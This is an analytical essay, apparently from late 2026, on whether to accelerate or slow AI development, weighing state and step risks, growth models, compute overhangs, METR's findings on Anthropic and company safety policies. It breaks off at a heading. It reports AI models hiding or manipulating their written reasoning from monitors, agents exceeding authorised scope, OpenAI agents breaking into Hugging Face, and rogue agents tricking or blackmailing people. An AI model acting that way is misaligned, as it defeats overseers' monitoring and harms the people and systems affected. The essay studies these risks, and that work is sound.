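Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a certain condition and builds up the longer we stay in it. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and in general doesn't depend on how long the move takes. Building advanced AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

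Suppose other dangers have a 0.2% chance of destroying civilisation each year, and a well-aligned superintelligence would end them. If we wait 50 years to build it, the chance that one of those dangers destroys civilisation first is about 10%. Waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from building the superintelligence by at least 10 percentage points.

Bostrom asks what would happen if someone could speed up everything. Nothing would change, because the same events would happen in the same order and people would be just as well prepared for them. Equal acceleration has the same result when AI can speed up all the safety work. He then imagines a lever that speeds up only the large-scale development of technology and society, while everyday human affairs keep their usual pace. If someone pulled it, people would see more inventions and political changes in a lifetime, but they would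 still take as long to read a report or argue about a law.

Pulling Bostrom's lever, which speeds up development, reduces state risks if it gets us sooner to a condition where those risks are lower. According to an EA Forum post, step risks give no general reason to hurry or delay. Much depends on which preparations for the step the lever also speeds up. Pulling it is dangerous because some preparation, called fixed-time work, stays at the everyday pace.

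The order in which technologies arrive also matters. Bostrom thinks superintelligence would reduce the risks from nanotechnology, but not the other way round. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology 10%. If superintelligence comes first and eliminates the risk from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, we face both risks and the total is 28%. But if the delay gives researchers time to cut the risk from superintelligence to 5%, the total falls to 14.5%, so waiting is safer.

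In 2014, Bostrom expected such a fall over several decades, mainly because people had only just begun to work on controlling superintelligence. He saw this as a very strong reason against building it extremely early. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his book, he also judged the state risks of continuing without superintelligence to be low compared with the step risk.

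The same summary reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. There are at least 10<sup>22</sup> stars, but we have seen no sign of a civilisation that has spread among them, so some stage between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must be very hard to get past. If that stage is still ahead of us, AI takeover probably isn't what stops most civilisations, because an AI that spread through space would be just as visible. The cause would have to be something else, perhaps something we haven't thought of, and waiting would be more dangerous than Bostrom supposed. One reader replied that the other known risks don't look deadly enough to explain why we see no such civilisations, which suggests that the hard stage is behind us. The objection relies heavily on our not having seen any aliens, but it shows how much the case for waiting depends on the other dangers being small.

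Bostrom has since become somewhat more favourable to speed. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes his working paper on the best time to build superintelligence as a mathematical case for cautious acceleration. The paper focuses on people already alive, for whom ageing is a state risk that is almost certain to kill them but that superintelligence might cure. People who also count future generations have less reason to hurry, because a cure delayed by 20 years would still help everyone born after that.

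### Getting rich enough to be safe

Economists have modeled the case for speed more formally. In the original version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that we live in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing it. Faster growth makes each year more dangerous at first, but *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that the added danger may be worth accepting because we get through the dangerous period in fewer years.

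Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the latest version of this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). They assume that some risky technology already exists, so standing still isn't safe. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, and people need 50 more years of technological progress to make it negligible. The chance of a catastrophe during those years is 39%. If all technology advances twice as fast, they need only 25 years, and the chance falls to 22%. If technology stops advancing, the 1% annual risk continues until a catastrophe happens.

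In this example the yearly risk stays the same until technology removes it. The model also lets risk rise with technology and fall with people's efforts to be safe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the formula as

m = m̃ × C<sup>ε</sup> × x<sup>β</sup>,

where m is the risk at a given time, C is consumption, and x is the share of output that people don't give up for the sake of safety. The constant m̃ sets the overall level of risk, while ε and β determine how strongly it responds to consumption and to safety efforts. If β is 4 and people give up half their output, x falls from 1 to 0.5 and the risk falls to a sixteenth, even before we count the effect of lower consumption.

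Richer people are willing to give up more for safety, because an extra dollar means less to them and they have a more comfortable life to lose in a catastrophe. So risk can rise as a society gets richer and then fall, as pollution sometimes does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) therefore concluded that speeding up every sector equally usually lowers total risk, except when policy failures are extreme enough or the acceleration itself adds to the danger.

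The policy exception may be large. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the original paper, pointed out that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that if people fix an AI system's values before they realise that higher consumption increases the risk, nobody may take the necessary precautions later. Aschenbrenner himself found that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly becomes less productive.

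Others doubt that the model describes the right danger. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, reports the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that the model links risk to consumption, whereas the growth of technology is a more plausible source of the worst risks. A reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* compared the path ahead to a mountain, with low risk where we stand and very high risk at the peak. In that case, stopping might be better than climbing faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can reply that people who stop still face a small risk every year, which over a long enough time will lead to catastrophe. But a stop doesn't have to be permanent, and people could use it to find a safer route.

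The exception for acceleration that itself adds risk matters most for AI. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business essay, quotes a passage on "transition risk", the risk that comes from experiments with new technology. If faster growth only brings the experiments forward, their number and the total risk stay the same. But if doing twice as many experiments in a year more than doubles that year's risk, faster growth increases the total.

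A simple version shows what follows from this. Let v be the speed of technological progress, with today's speed equal to 1, and δ the yearly state risk. Suppose the yearly transition risk is k × v<sup>2</sup>, so that doubling the speed quadruples it. Each unit of progress takes 1/v years, so for small risks the total per unit is roughly

δ/v + k × v.

This is lowest when v is the square root of δ/k. If δ and k are both 1%, today's speed is the safest. With k still at 1%, twice today's speed is safest if the state risk δ is 4%, and about a third of today's speed is safest if it is 0.1%. The best speed is above zero whenever there is any state risk, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner found in their model. They add that the best speed may easily be high. But it can also be much slower than today's.

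Some work takes a fixed amount of time, so when AI advances faster, people finish less of that work before each step. This is a reason to expect each step to be riskier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is also about technology in general, and faster AI research might speed up vaccine factories, courts and the rest of the economy much less than it speeds up AI. Anyone who uses their model to defend faster AI has to show that this doesn't happen or doesn't matter.

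### Christiano's neutral view

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, has argued that speeding up progress in general changes little in the long run. If technology, wealth and people's ability to solve problems all advance together, society faces each danger sooner but equally prepared. Speed matters mainly because of processes whose pace doesn't depend on progress, such as asteroid strikes and ageing. And if humanity has a very long future, reaching it a few years earlier adds little to its value.

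This claim is more cautious than Aschenbrenner's, and it seems right as long as all the preparation speeds up too. The time that some safety work takes, like the risk from asteroids, doesn't depend on how fast AI advances. But while asteroids are a reason to move faster, this work is a reason to move slower, since moving faster leaves less time for it.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says that people should probably slow AI progress now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later when it matters. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. This is consistent with his argument about general progress, because security and governance aren't speeding up along with AI.

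### Learning from stronger models

Researchers may learn more about alignment in one year with a powerful model than in several years with a weak one. If so, building powerful models earlier makes the remaining calendar time more useful. Hobbhahn and Räuker, who set out the considerations for and against speeding up AI, think some acceleration is easier to justify if alignment gets easier with larger models.

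Pachocki reports that OpenAI's progress on alignment and monitoring has been closely tied to general AI progress. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind those people prefer. Another is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Developers couldn't do this until they had models that reasoned this way.

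But further progress is making that second method less reliable. Pachocki says that newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers often have to supervise those messages in training. This supervision encourages models to make their reasoning look good. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it out. He hopes OpenAI can overcome these problems, but for now, researchers who study stronger models lose some of their ability to see what those models are thinking.

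Hobbhahn and Räuker also object to building stronger models just to test safety methods on them. They compare it to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. The virus might escape, and so might the model or the method for building it. An advance that gives safety researchers better models to study also gives capability researchers better tools, and most of the people who use it won't be working on safety. Hobbhahn and Räuker estimated that only about 1 in 100 AI papers published in 2021 focused on safety, though the share may have changed since then.

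### Unused computing power

Another argument for moving early is that it prevents an overhang, a stock of computing power or knowledge that developers could use to build stronger models but haven't yet. Suppose the chips available for training double every year, and developers stop building larger models for three years. When they start again, their next model can use eight times as much computing power as the last. Without the stop, they would have reached that level in three yearly doublings, with a year to study each model before the next.

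Bostrom saw the same danger but thought the answer was slower progress in hardware. *Superintelligence 27* lists his reasons. If many chips are sitting unused when someone builds advanced AI, it could improve very quickly, and people would have less chance to respond or to limit its access to hardware. Small projects, which are less likely to be careful, would also have a better chance of building it first. On this view, developers who plan to pause should still do so, but try to keep spare chips from piling up.

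Unused knowledge can accumulate too. For a few years, only a small group of users knew that language models did better when told to reason step by step. Once the method became widely known, companies began training models to reason this way, and capabilities rose significantly. Christiano has argued that discovering such capabilities early helps by removing the overhang, so that developers don't find several improvements at once when models are already dangerous.

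One critic illustrated when this benefit would be clear by imagining a button that instantly completes half of the remaining capability research, then stops all such research for as long as that half would have taken. In the running example, AI systems would immediately gain 5 years' worth of capabilities and then gain nothing for 5 years. They would still reach the threshold in year 10, but safety researchers would spend the first 5 years working with much stronger models. Pressing the button would be worthwhile if those models were safe to study.

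In practice, nothing guarantees that progress will stop after a discovery. A new capability may attract investors and give researchers ideas for the next one. Without the 5-year stop, AI systems reach the threshold in year 5, and the 8 years of safety work finishes up to 3 years late, depending on how much the stronger models speed it up. The critic therefore thought that removing an overhang is clearly good only if someone would almost certainly have removed it anyway and removing it early doesn't speed up later progress.

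If capabilities grow at a steady percentage rate, a discovery that puts the field one month ahead brings the threshold one month closer, whether it happens now or in five years. It does more damage only if it also raises the growth rate. Some opponents of early discoveries therefore go too far when they argue that even a small one does growing damage because progress compounds.

A pause followed by a jump doesn't necessarily leave less calendar time than no pause. If developers stop for three years and then catch up completely, they reach the threshold at about the date they would have reached it anyway. Work that takes a fixed amount of time loses nothing if people can start it without the stronger models. But the jump hurts safety work that needs practice with each new generation of models, such as learning how they fail. The overhang argument is strong if most of the remaining work needs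 this practice, and weak if most of it is institutional or conceptual.

### Defence against other AI

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people need them to defend against other AI. Models are becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems, and he believes there is only a short time to use the best available ones to secure critical systems. He expects the danger to grow as people build agents to do harm. Those agents may go beyond what their operators intended, and he thinks some will pursue their own aims by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people. AI may also make it easier to engineer pathogens.

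He wants powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act, and invent new kinds of protection. In Bostrom's terms, other people's AI is a state risk that grows every year. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, it may have nothing strong enough to defend against what they build.

Pachocki limits this argument by saying that the need for defence must not become an "excuse for recklessness". Racing forward at all costs seems absurd to him given the stakes. He says that developers should scale up AI only as far as their confidence in its safety allows. He also doesn't think that greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for researchers collectively, especially in the short term.

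The limit matters because the argument depends on the defending AI being aligned. A misaligned agent with access to every power station's computers could do enormous damage. Some of the defence also doesn't require smarter models. Companies can start fixing their software with the models they already have, and could keep doing so during a pause in training new ones.

Training faster can shorten the time for defence. Suppose careless rivals are six months behind, and securing the most important systems takes nine months because their owners have to test and install every fix. The rivals will have a model as good as today's best three months before the work is done. If all developers then move twice as fast, the rivals are only three months behind, and defenders have to do nine months of work in three. Stronger AI might help them do that if the slow part is finding flaws or writing fixes, but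 it will help much less if hospitals and power companies are slow to install them. A developer that keeps its model secret may gain more time, but only if nobody steals it.

### How much work is slow, and how dangerous it is to wait

People who disagree about speed may accept all of this reasoning but disagree about how much safety work takes a fixed amount of time and how much danger we will face from other sources while we wait. Suppose superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If much of the remaining safety work takes a fixed amount of time, waiting five years might reduce the risk to 12%. If AI could do nearly all of that work quickly, the same wait might reduce it only to 19%.

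| Chance of surviving both the wait and the arrival of superintelligence | Other dangers are 0.1% a year | Other dangers are 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| A lot of fixed-time work | 88% | 76% |
| Little fixed-time work | 81% | 70% |

If a lot of safety work takes a fixed amount of time, waiting is better than going ahead today as long as the other dangers stay below about 1.9% a year, but that threshold drops to about 0.25% if little of the work does. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the amount of fixed-time work or the other dangers well. Still, they show why someone who expects AI to do nearly all the safety work can oppose waiting even when the other dangers are fairly small.

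Natural disasters account for only a small part of existential risk, so a yearly danger as high as 3% would have to come mostly from people and what they build. Much of it could come from other companies' AI. In that case, the danger Pachocki describes keeps growing if one company stops alone, but much less of it builds up if its rivals stop too. His defence argument is therefore much stronger against one company stopping by itself than against a slowdown that includes its rivals.

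## Whether safety is in fact speeding up as much as capabilities

People who aren't worried about losing calendar time mostly expect AI to do the remaining safety work quickly. By November 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up capability research, at least at one company. There is much less evidence about safety research, partly because there is no agreed way to measure its speed.

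### What AI can take over first

Capability researchers usually have a number to improve, such as a benchmark score or the cost of a training run, which makes their work easier to automate. If developers can easily check whether an AI system has done a job well, they can train it on the results of those checks, or try many approaches and keep the ones that work.

Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people check it. "Number-go-up" research has a clear metric. Normal science needs experiments and some interpretation, but people have a good record of judging it. People can do little to check conceptual research except think about it. Carlsmith considers a lot of alignment research to be normal science, so he is fairly optimistic about automating it, though he expects it to be harder to automate than number-go-up research. He is more worried about the conceptual part of alignment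 research.

Even a small amount of conceptual research could delay safety work as a whole. Suppose AI makes number-go-up research ten times as fast and normal science four times as fast, but doesn't speed up conceptual research at all. In the running example, the threshold is 10 years away at today's speed. If 6 of those years are number-go-up work and 4 are normal science, AI systems reach the threshold after 1.6 years. If the 8 years of safety work consist of 2 years of number-go-up work, 4 of normal science and 2 of conceptual research, the safety work takes 3.2 years, including the full 2 years of conceptual research. If AI also made conceptual research four times as fast, the total would fall to 1.7 years, and the safety work would be finished about five weeks after the threshold.

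Carlsmith mentions other handicaps. Alignment is a young field, so AI systems have few examples of good work to learn from, and experts disagree about which existing work is good. Someone reviewing a human colleague's paper can often assume that the colleague was trying to get it right, but that assumption is less safe with an AI system. Making AI good at any particular job also takes a lot of tedious effort, which developers may not put in for alignment.

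Capability research may lose its advantage over time. Some capability research is also hard to check, as is much of the other work companies want to sell AI for, so they will spend heavily on better ways of checking. AI systems that can do normal science on alignment could also test methods for supervising conceptual work, which would help automate that work next. Carlsmith expects any AI capable of taking control from humanity to be able to do alignment research as well as top human experts. If so, somebody will probably have a system that could do this research for at least a while before a catastrophe, though they may not manage to get the research out of it safely.

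This fits Owen Cotton-Barratt's expectation that the safety tax will fall once moderately superintelligent systems have done most of the theory.

But even a temporary advantage for capability research can last too long. Carlsmith worries that AI may become good at science in general only after capability research has taken off, when developers have used up much of the time they needed and their systems are more likely to be scheming. Suppose that five years from now AI makes capability research ten times as fast, and safety research gets the same boost two years later. AI systems reach the threshold six months after the first boost, when people have done only 5.5 of the 8 units of safety work. If the order is reversed, people finish the safety work less than four months after the first boost, and AI systems reach the threshold two years after that.

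### A forecast for ten areas of research

One forecaster tried to work out the order in which AI would make ten areas of research ten times as fast, without guessing at dates. Five of the areas were in safety and five in capabilities. The forecaster scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with a higher score meaning that AI could speed it up more easily:

- how easily people can check the results (weight 2.5);
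- whether progress is short of labour, which AI can supply, or of computing power, which it can't (2.5);
- how much of the work is routine engineering, as opposed to new insight (1.5);
- how short the tasks are (1.0);
- how much companies stand to gain from automating the area (0.5);
- how little damage a scheming AI could do to the research (0.4);
- how many papers and programs AI can learn from (0.2).

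| Safety research | Score | Capability research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model carry out tasks) | 7.35 |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned system can do) | 5.78 | More efficient training and use of models | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Producing and selecting training data | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to check) | 4.76 | Post-training (further training after the main run) | 6.21 |
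| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Better algorithms for the main training run | 5.37 |
| Average | 5.21 | Average | 6.45 |

The forecaster concluded that AI would speed up most areas of capability research tenfold before it does the same for most areas of safety research. The main exception is research on algorithms for the main training run, which needs so much computing power that extra AI labour may not help much.

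The seven factors don't all favor capabilities. Safety research is much harder to check, which alone puts capabilities 1.2 points ahead, but it is also less often short of computing power, which cancels almost all of that lead. So most of the final difference comes from factors the forecaster weighted less heavily: the share of routine engineering, the risk from scheming and the companies' incentives. Doubling only the weight on computing power would shrink the overall lead from 1.24 points to about 0.14.

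The forecaster admits that the result is quite fragile. It is based on about a week of thinking, and the scores average one person's judgements with ratings from three chatbots. They leave out how well people can divide up the work, where AI systems would have to wait for people, and what happens when researchers move from an automated area to another one. They also don't measure how long the lead would last. If all ten areas got their boost within a month of each other, the order would hardly matter.

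A commenter argued that capability research may get harder to automate. Once AI systems can do most tasks that take a week, researchers need even longer tasks to tell whether a change has improved the systems, so every test is slow. A lot of safety research can still use short tasks. But the commenter conceded that the argument doesn't apply to making a model cheaper to train or run, since its abilities stay the same, or to the main training run, where researchers already have a quick measure of progress. Efficiency work is one of the two areas with the highest scores, so capability researchers could get a lot of help from AI before slow tests became a problem.

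Another commenter pointed out that quantity sometimes matters more than quality. Mediocre examples of sabotage are useful for testing AI control if there are many of them, unlike mediocre ideas for improving a training run. The forecaster agreed, and thought the same was true of tests for dangerous capabilities. AI control and dangerous capability testing are already the two safety areas with the highest scores.

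### METR's look inside Anthropic

The best evidence on how fast capability research is progressing comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and efficiency, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews.

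Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their clearest public evidence is Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

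People who see only the released models could easily miss this acceleration. The blogger thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic built Claude Mythos and no other change in speed. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to believe. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

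METR is confident that Anthropic didn't achieve this by increasing its computing power for training faster than before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. One cause of earlier acceleration across the industry was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, and that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. But METR's comparison period already includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival can't easily explain all of the doubling since.

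Anthropic's staff report a far larger effect. In informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. The answers took little effort, and one person's productivity isn't the speed of a whole company. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't help with the rest, the work as a whole would go only twice as fast. If it made that 55% only 6 times as fast, the whole would still go 1.8 times as fast, so a doubling in reported productivity might barely change the company's rate of progress.

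The doubling applies to tasks that software or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much. METR could also be overestimating the acceleration if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, or underestimating it if some kinds of progress have sped up again very recently or if benchmarks understate how much more the models can do in practice.

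I don't think readers should take much comfort from messy tasks.

Breaking into a computer network is a fairly well-specified task, because the attacker can tell whether it has worked. Conceptual safety research is among the messiest kinds of research. If AI is improving fastest at tasks with a clear score, it may become dangerous in some ways well before it can help much with the hardest safety work.

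METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more data.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. His agreement with many of METR's conclusions is some evidence for them, although he and METR were looking at the same data.

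### Anthropic's own estimates

METR's figure seems to clash with what Anthropic had been saying. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. In September, it reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Its later estimate, published with the model Haiku 5.5, was a factor of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

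*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public August statement with the version METR read, which expressed less certainty. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

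METR and Anthropic may disagree less than it appears, because METR's doubling includes every cause of faster progress, while Anthropic's September finding covers only the part due to AI. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made research about 1.8 times as fast, which is short of a doubling. If progress has tripled, as at the top of METR's range, the same share would mean AI alone has made research about 2.6 times as fast. So they could both be right at METR's central estimate, and they clearly conflict only if the true figure is towards the top of METR's range.

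The exact figure matters a good deal for safety. In the version of the running example that ends with an 18-month trial, if capability research goes 1.3 times as fast, the rest of the safety work has to go only 5% faster. That work has to go 1.9 times as fast if capability research doubles in speed, and 3.5 times as fast if it triples. Within METR's range, safety work could therefore need anything from a small speed-up to one that nobody has shown in safety research.

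### How much help safety research is getting

METR studied whether Anthropic's capability progress had sped up and how much of any speedup was due to AI. Neither question is about safety research, so there is no comparable figure for safety to set against the doubling.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic estimates that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D during one week in July 2026 went to safety. The share was about 12% for the part of AI R&D that AI itself was driving. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

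The difference between the two shares is mildly encouraging. If the total includes the AI-driven work, the AI-driven fraction of safety computing was about twice that of R&D computing overall. This could mean that safety researchers at Anthropic are making good use of AI, or just that capability researchers use most of their chips for large training runs. And 88% of the AI-driven computing still went to work other than safety.

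Anthropic's August experiment, in which Claude carried out automated research and reduced ten kinds of alignment failure, is better evidence that AI can speed up some safety work. Twenty-eight human researchers worked on seven of the ten for comparison. Even a decisive win over them would leave the main question open, because all ten problems came with a way of scoring the answer. That makes them similar to number-go-up research, where both Carlsmith and the forecaster would expect AI to do well.

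Somebody also had to discover and describe these failures before Claude could start. Suppose people take a year to find and understand a new kind of failure and six months to fix it. If AI makes the fixing ten times as fast, the whole job takes about 12 and a half months instead of 18, which is only 1.4 times as fast. Safety researchers would gain much more if AI could also find failures that nobody had thought to look for, but the study did not test whether it can.

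To compare the study with METR's doubling, we would need to know how long the same fixes would have taken without Claude, and what share of safety research consists of similar problems. The study does suggest that safety researchers can get more out of AI by reframing their problems so that progress can be scored. The forecaster also recommends this, and gives the example of building models that misbehave in known ways so that others can practise detecting the misbehaviour. The danger is that people will work on whatever they can score and neglect the rest.

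### Whether the models are getting safer

Another approach is to look at the models that research produces rather than at its speed. Boaz Barak complained that alignment is improving more slowly than the stakes are rising. The models from summer and autumn 2026 mostly fit that description.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor. So one part of safety has improved while another has got worse, and it isn't obvious whether the model is safer overall. Suppose the old model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 tasks and monitors catch 9 of those cases, while the new one misbehaves in 5 and monitors catch 3. The new model misbehaves half as often, but the number of uncaught cases has risen from 1 to 2.

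Worse monitoring also makes the claim of better alignment harder to trust, because developers have relied on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it misbehaves less or just hides its misbehavior better. OpenAI may well be right about Astra, but if the trends Jakub Pachocki described continue, written reasoning will be weaker evidence about the next model's alignment.

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the company had shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This suggests that OpenAI could build a model that it could not yet make safe enough to release, but also that its tests worked and that it acted on the results. Shelving a release doesn't remove all of the danger, because a model can do harm while only its developer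 is using it, as OpenAI's own agents did when they broke into Hugging Face that summer.

Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment also rose, from "very low" for Claude Opus 5, released in July, to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. If the ratings mean the same thing both times, two months of safety work didn't fully offset whatever made the newer model more dangerous. We can't tell how far the risk rose, because the ratings are words rather than numbers. Anthropic might also have become less sure of its earlier judgement without the danger changing much.

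A rating of "low" is still compatible with having done enough. An outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about a related danger, that AI which automates research could lead to a catastrophe. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but says those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a November comment quoted by thezvi. From her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, it looked as if the company had already crossed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research.

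Some evidence also comes from models at work. Business Today reports that in August, about 30,000 AI agents were running at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company analysed more than a billion of their decisions and found that its monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in a month. About 50 serious cases a week reached human reviewers. If the agents did ten times as much work and behaved no better, the reviewers would have about 500 cases a week, and they can't read ten times as fast. A single month's figures don't show whether the agents are improving, and they leave out anything the monitoring system missed.

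### What the evidence implies on each meaning

In the table, the companies' statements about their own models are assumed to be accurate. The gap is between a developer's capability frontier and its safety range, in Carlsmith's sense.

| Evidence | Safety advances as fast as capabilities | The gap doesn't grow | Enough work is finished before the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability progress has roughly doubled in speed (METR) | No verdict. Safety would have to speed up as much, and nobody has measured whether it has | No verdict, for the same reason | No verdict, but there is less calendar time than there would have been |
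| Claude's methods reduced ten known alignment failures | No verdict. Some safety work can go faster, by an unknown amount | No verdict | No verdict. These may not be the failures that matter most at the threshold |
| GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor | No verdict. One part of safety improved and another got worse | No verdict | No verdict |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | No verdict. One model doesn't give a speed | Not keeping pace, if OpenAI judged this model by the same standard as GPT-6 Astra, which it did release | Not ready to release this model, so OpenAI held it back. No verdict on catastrophe |
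| Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low" | Not keeping pace with what each new model requires. No verdict on the plain speeds | Probably not keeping pace, if both ratings use the same standard | Keeping pace so far, if a "low" risk is tolerable |
| Catastrophic risk from automated research was low for Anthropic's July models (METR) | No verdict | No verdict | Keeping pace for those models. No verdict on later ones |

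## What companies' rules and proposed laws require, and how much time they would buy

Most companies' safety rules rest on the principle that a developer shouldn't go ahead with a system until it has done enough safety work for that system, however fast its research is moving. OpenAI followed this principle when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. This is the threshold meaning of keeping pace. Since the summer of 2026, employees and executives of the same companies have also asked for limits on speed, which work differently and can fail in different ways.

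### Rules that stop at a threshold

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks, OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High and a Critical level. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards during development too, since a model that dangerous could do harm before release.

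Each level is a dangerous capability threshold, C\*, and the safeguards are part of the safety requirement, R(C\*). But the framework lets OpenAI relax this requirement if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that the overall risk won't rise much.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 as a stricter version of the same idea, with a promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outran the company's ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge, and it no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Whether it must pause now depends partly on how close its rivals are, which has no bearing on how dangerous its own model is. A company can defend this by arguing that pausing alone would only hand the lead to a less careful competitor.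 But if every company reasons this way in a close race, none of them has to pause.

### Evidence before the next step

A list of thresholds covers only the dangers foreseen when it was written. A safety case covers more, because the developer has to argue, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. If the developer can't do this, it doesn't go ahead, even if nobody has shown that the system is dangerous. Under OpenAI's September 2026 text on safety cases, the company would need such evidence before continuing training. Jakub Pachocki's mandated safety bars would add an outside enforcer. Both require S ≥ R(C) at every step.

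If well enforced, such a rule holds developers back until the work is done. In the running example, when both kinds of research go five times as fast, the 18-month trial ends almost ten months after AI systems could have reached the threshold. The rule would delay developers by those ten months, and nobody would have to guess the length of the delay in advance.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a different kind of limit, on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the company's reasoning is that even an AI that shared human values perfectly could escape people's control if it was too far beyond their understanding. The limit would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would also have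 to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each capability threshold.

This combines the threshold meaning with a gap meaning, though the gap is between AI and people instead of between capabilities and safety. Such a limit could greatly slow capabilities. Suppose people can supervise systems up to 50 points above human level, and AI gains 100 points a year. AI would reach the limit six months after passing human level, and could then advance only as fast as supervision improves, perhaps 10 points a year.

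OpenAI proposes to measure capability mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI reports that Pachocki admitted perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous while its score stayed the same. The proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, and what would happen if one didn't.

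### The letter and the two essays

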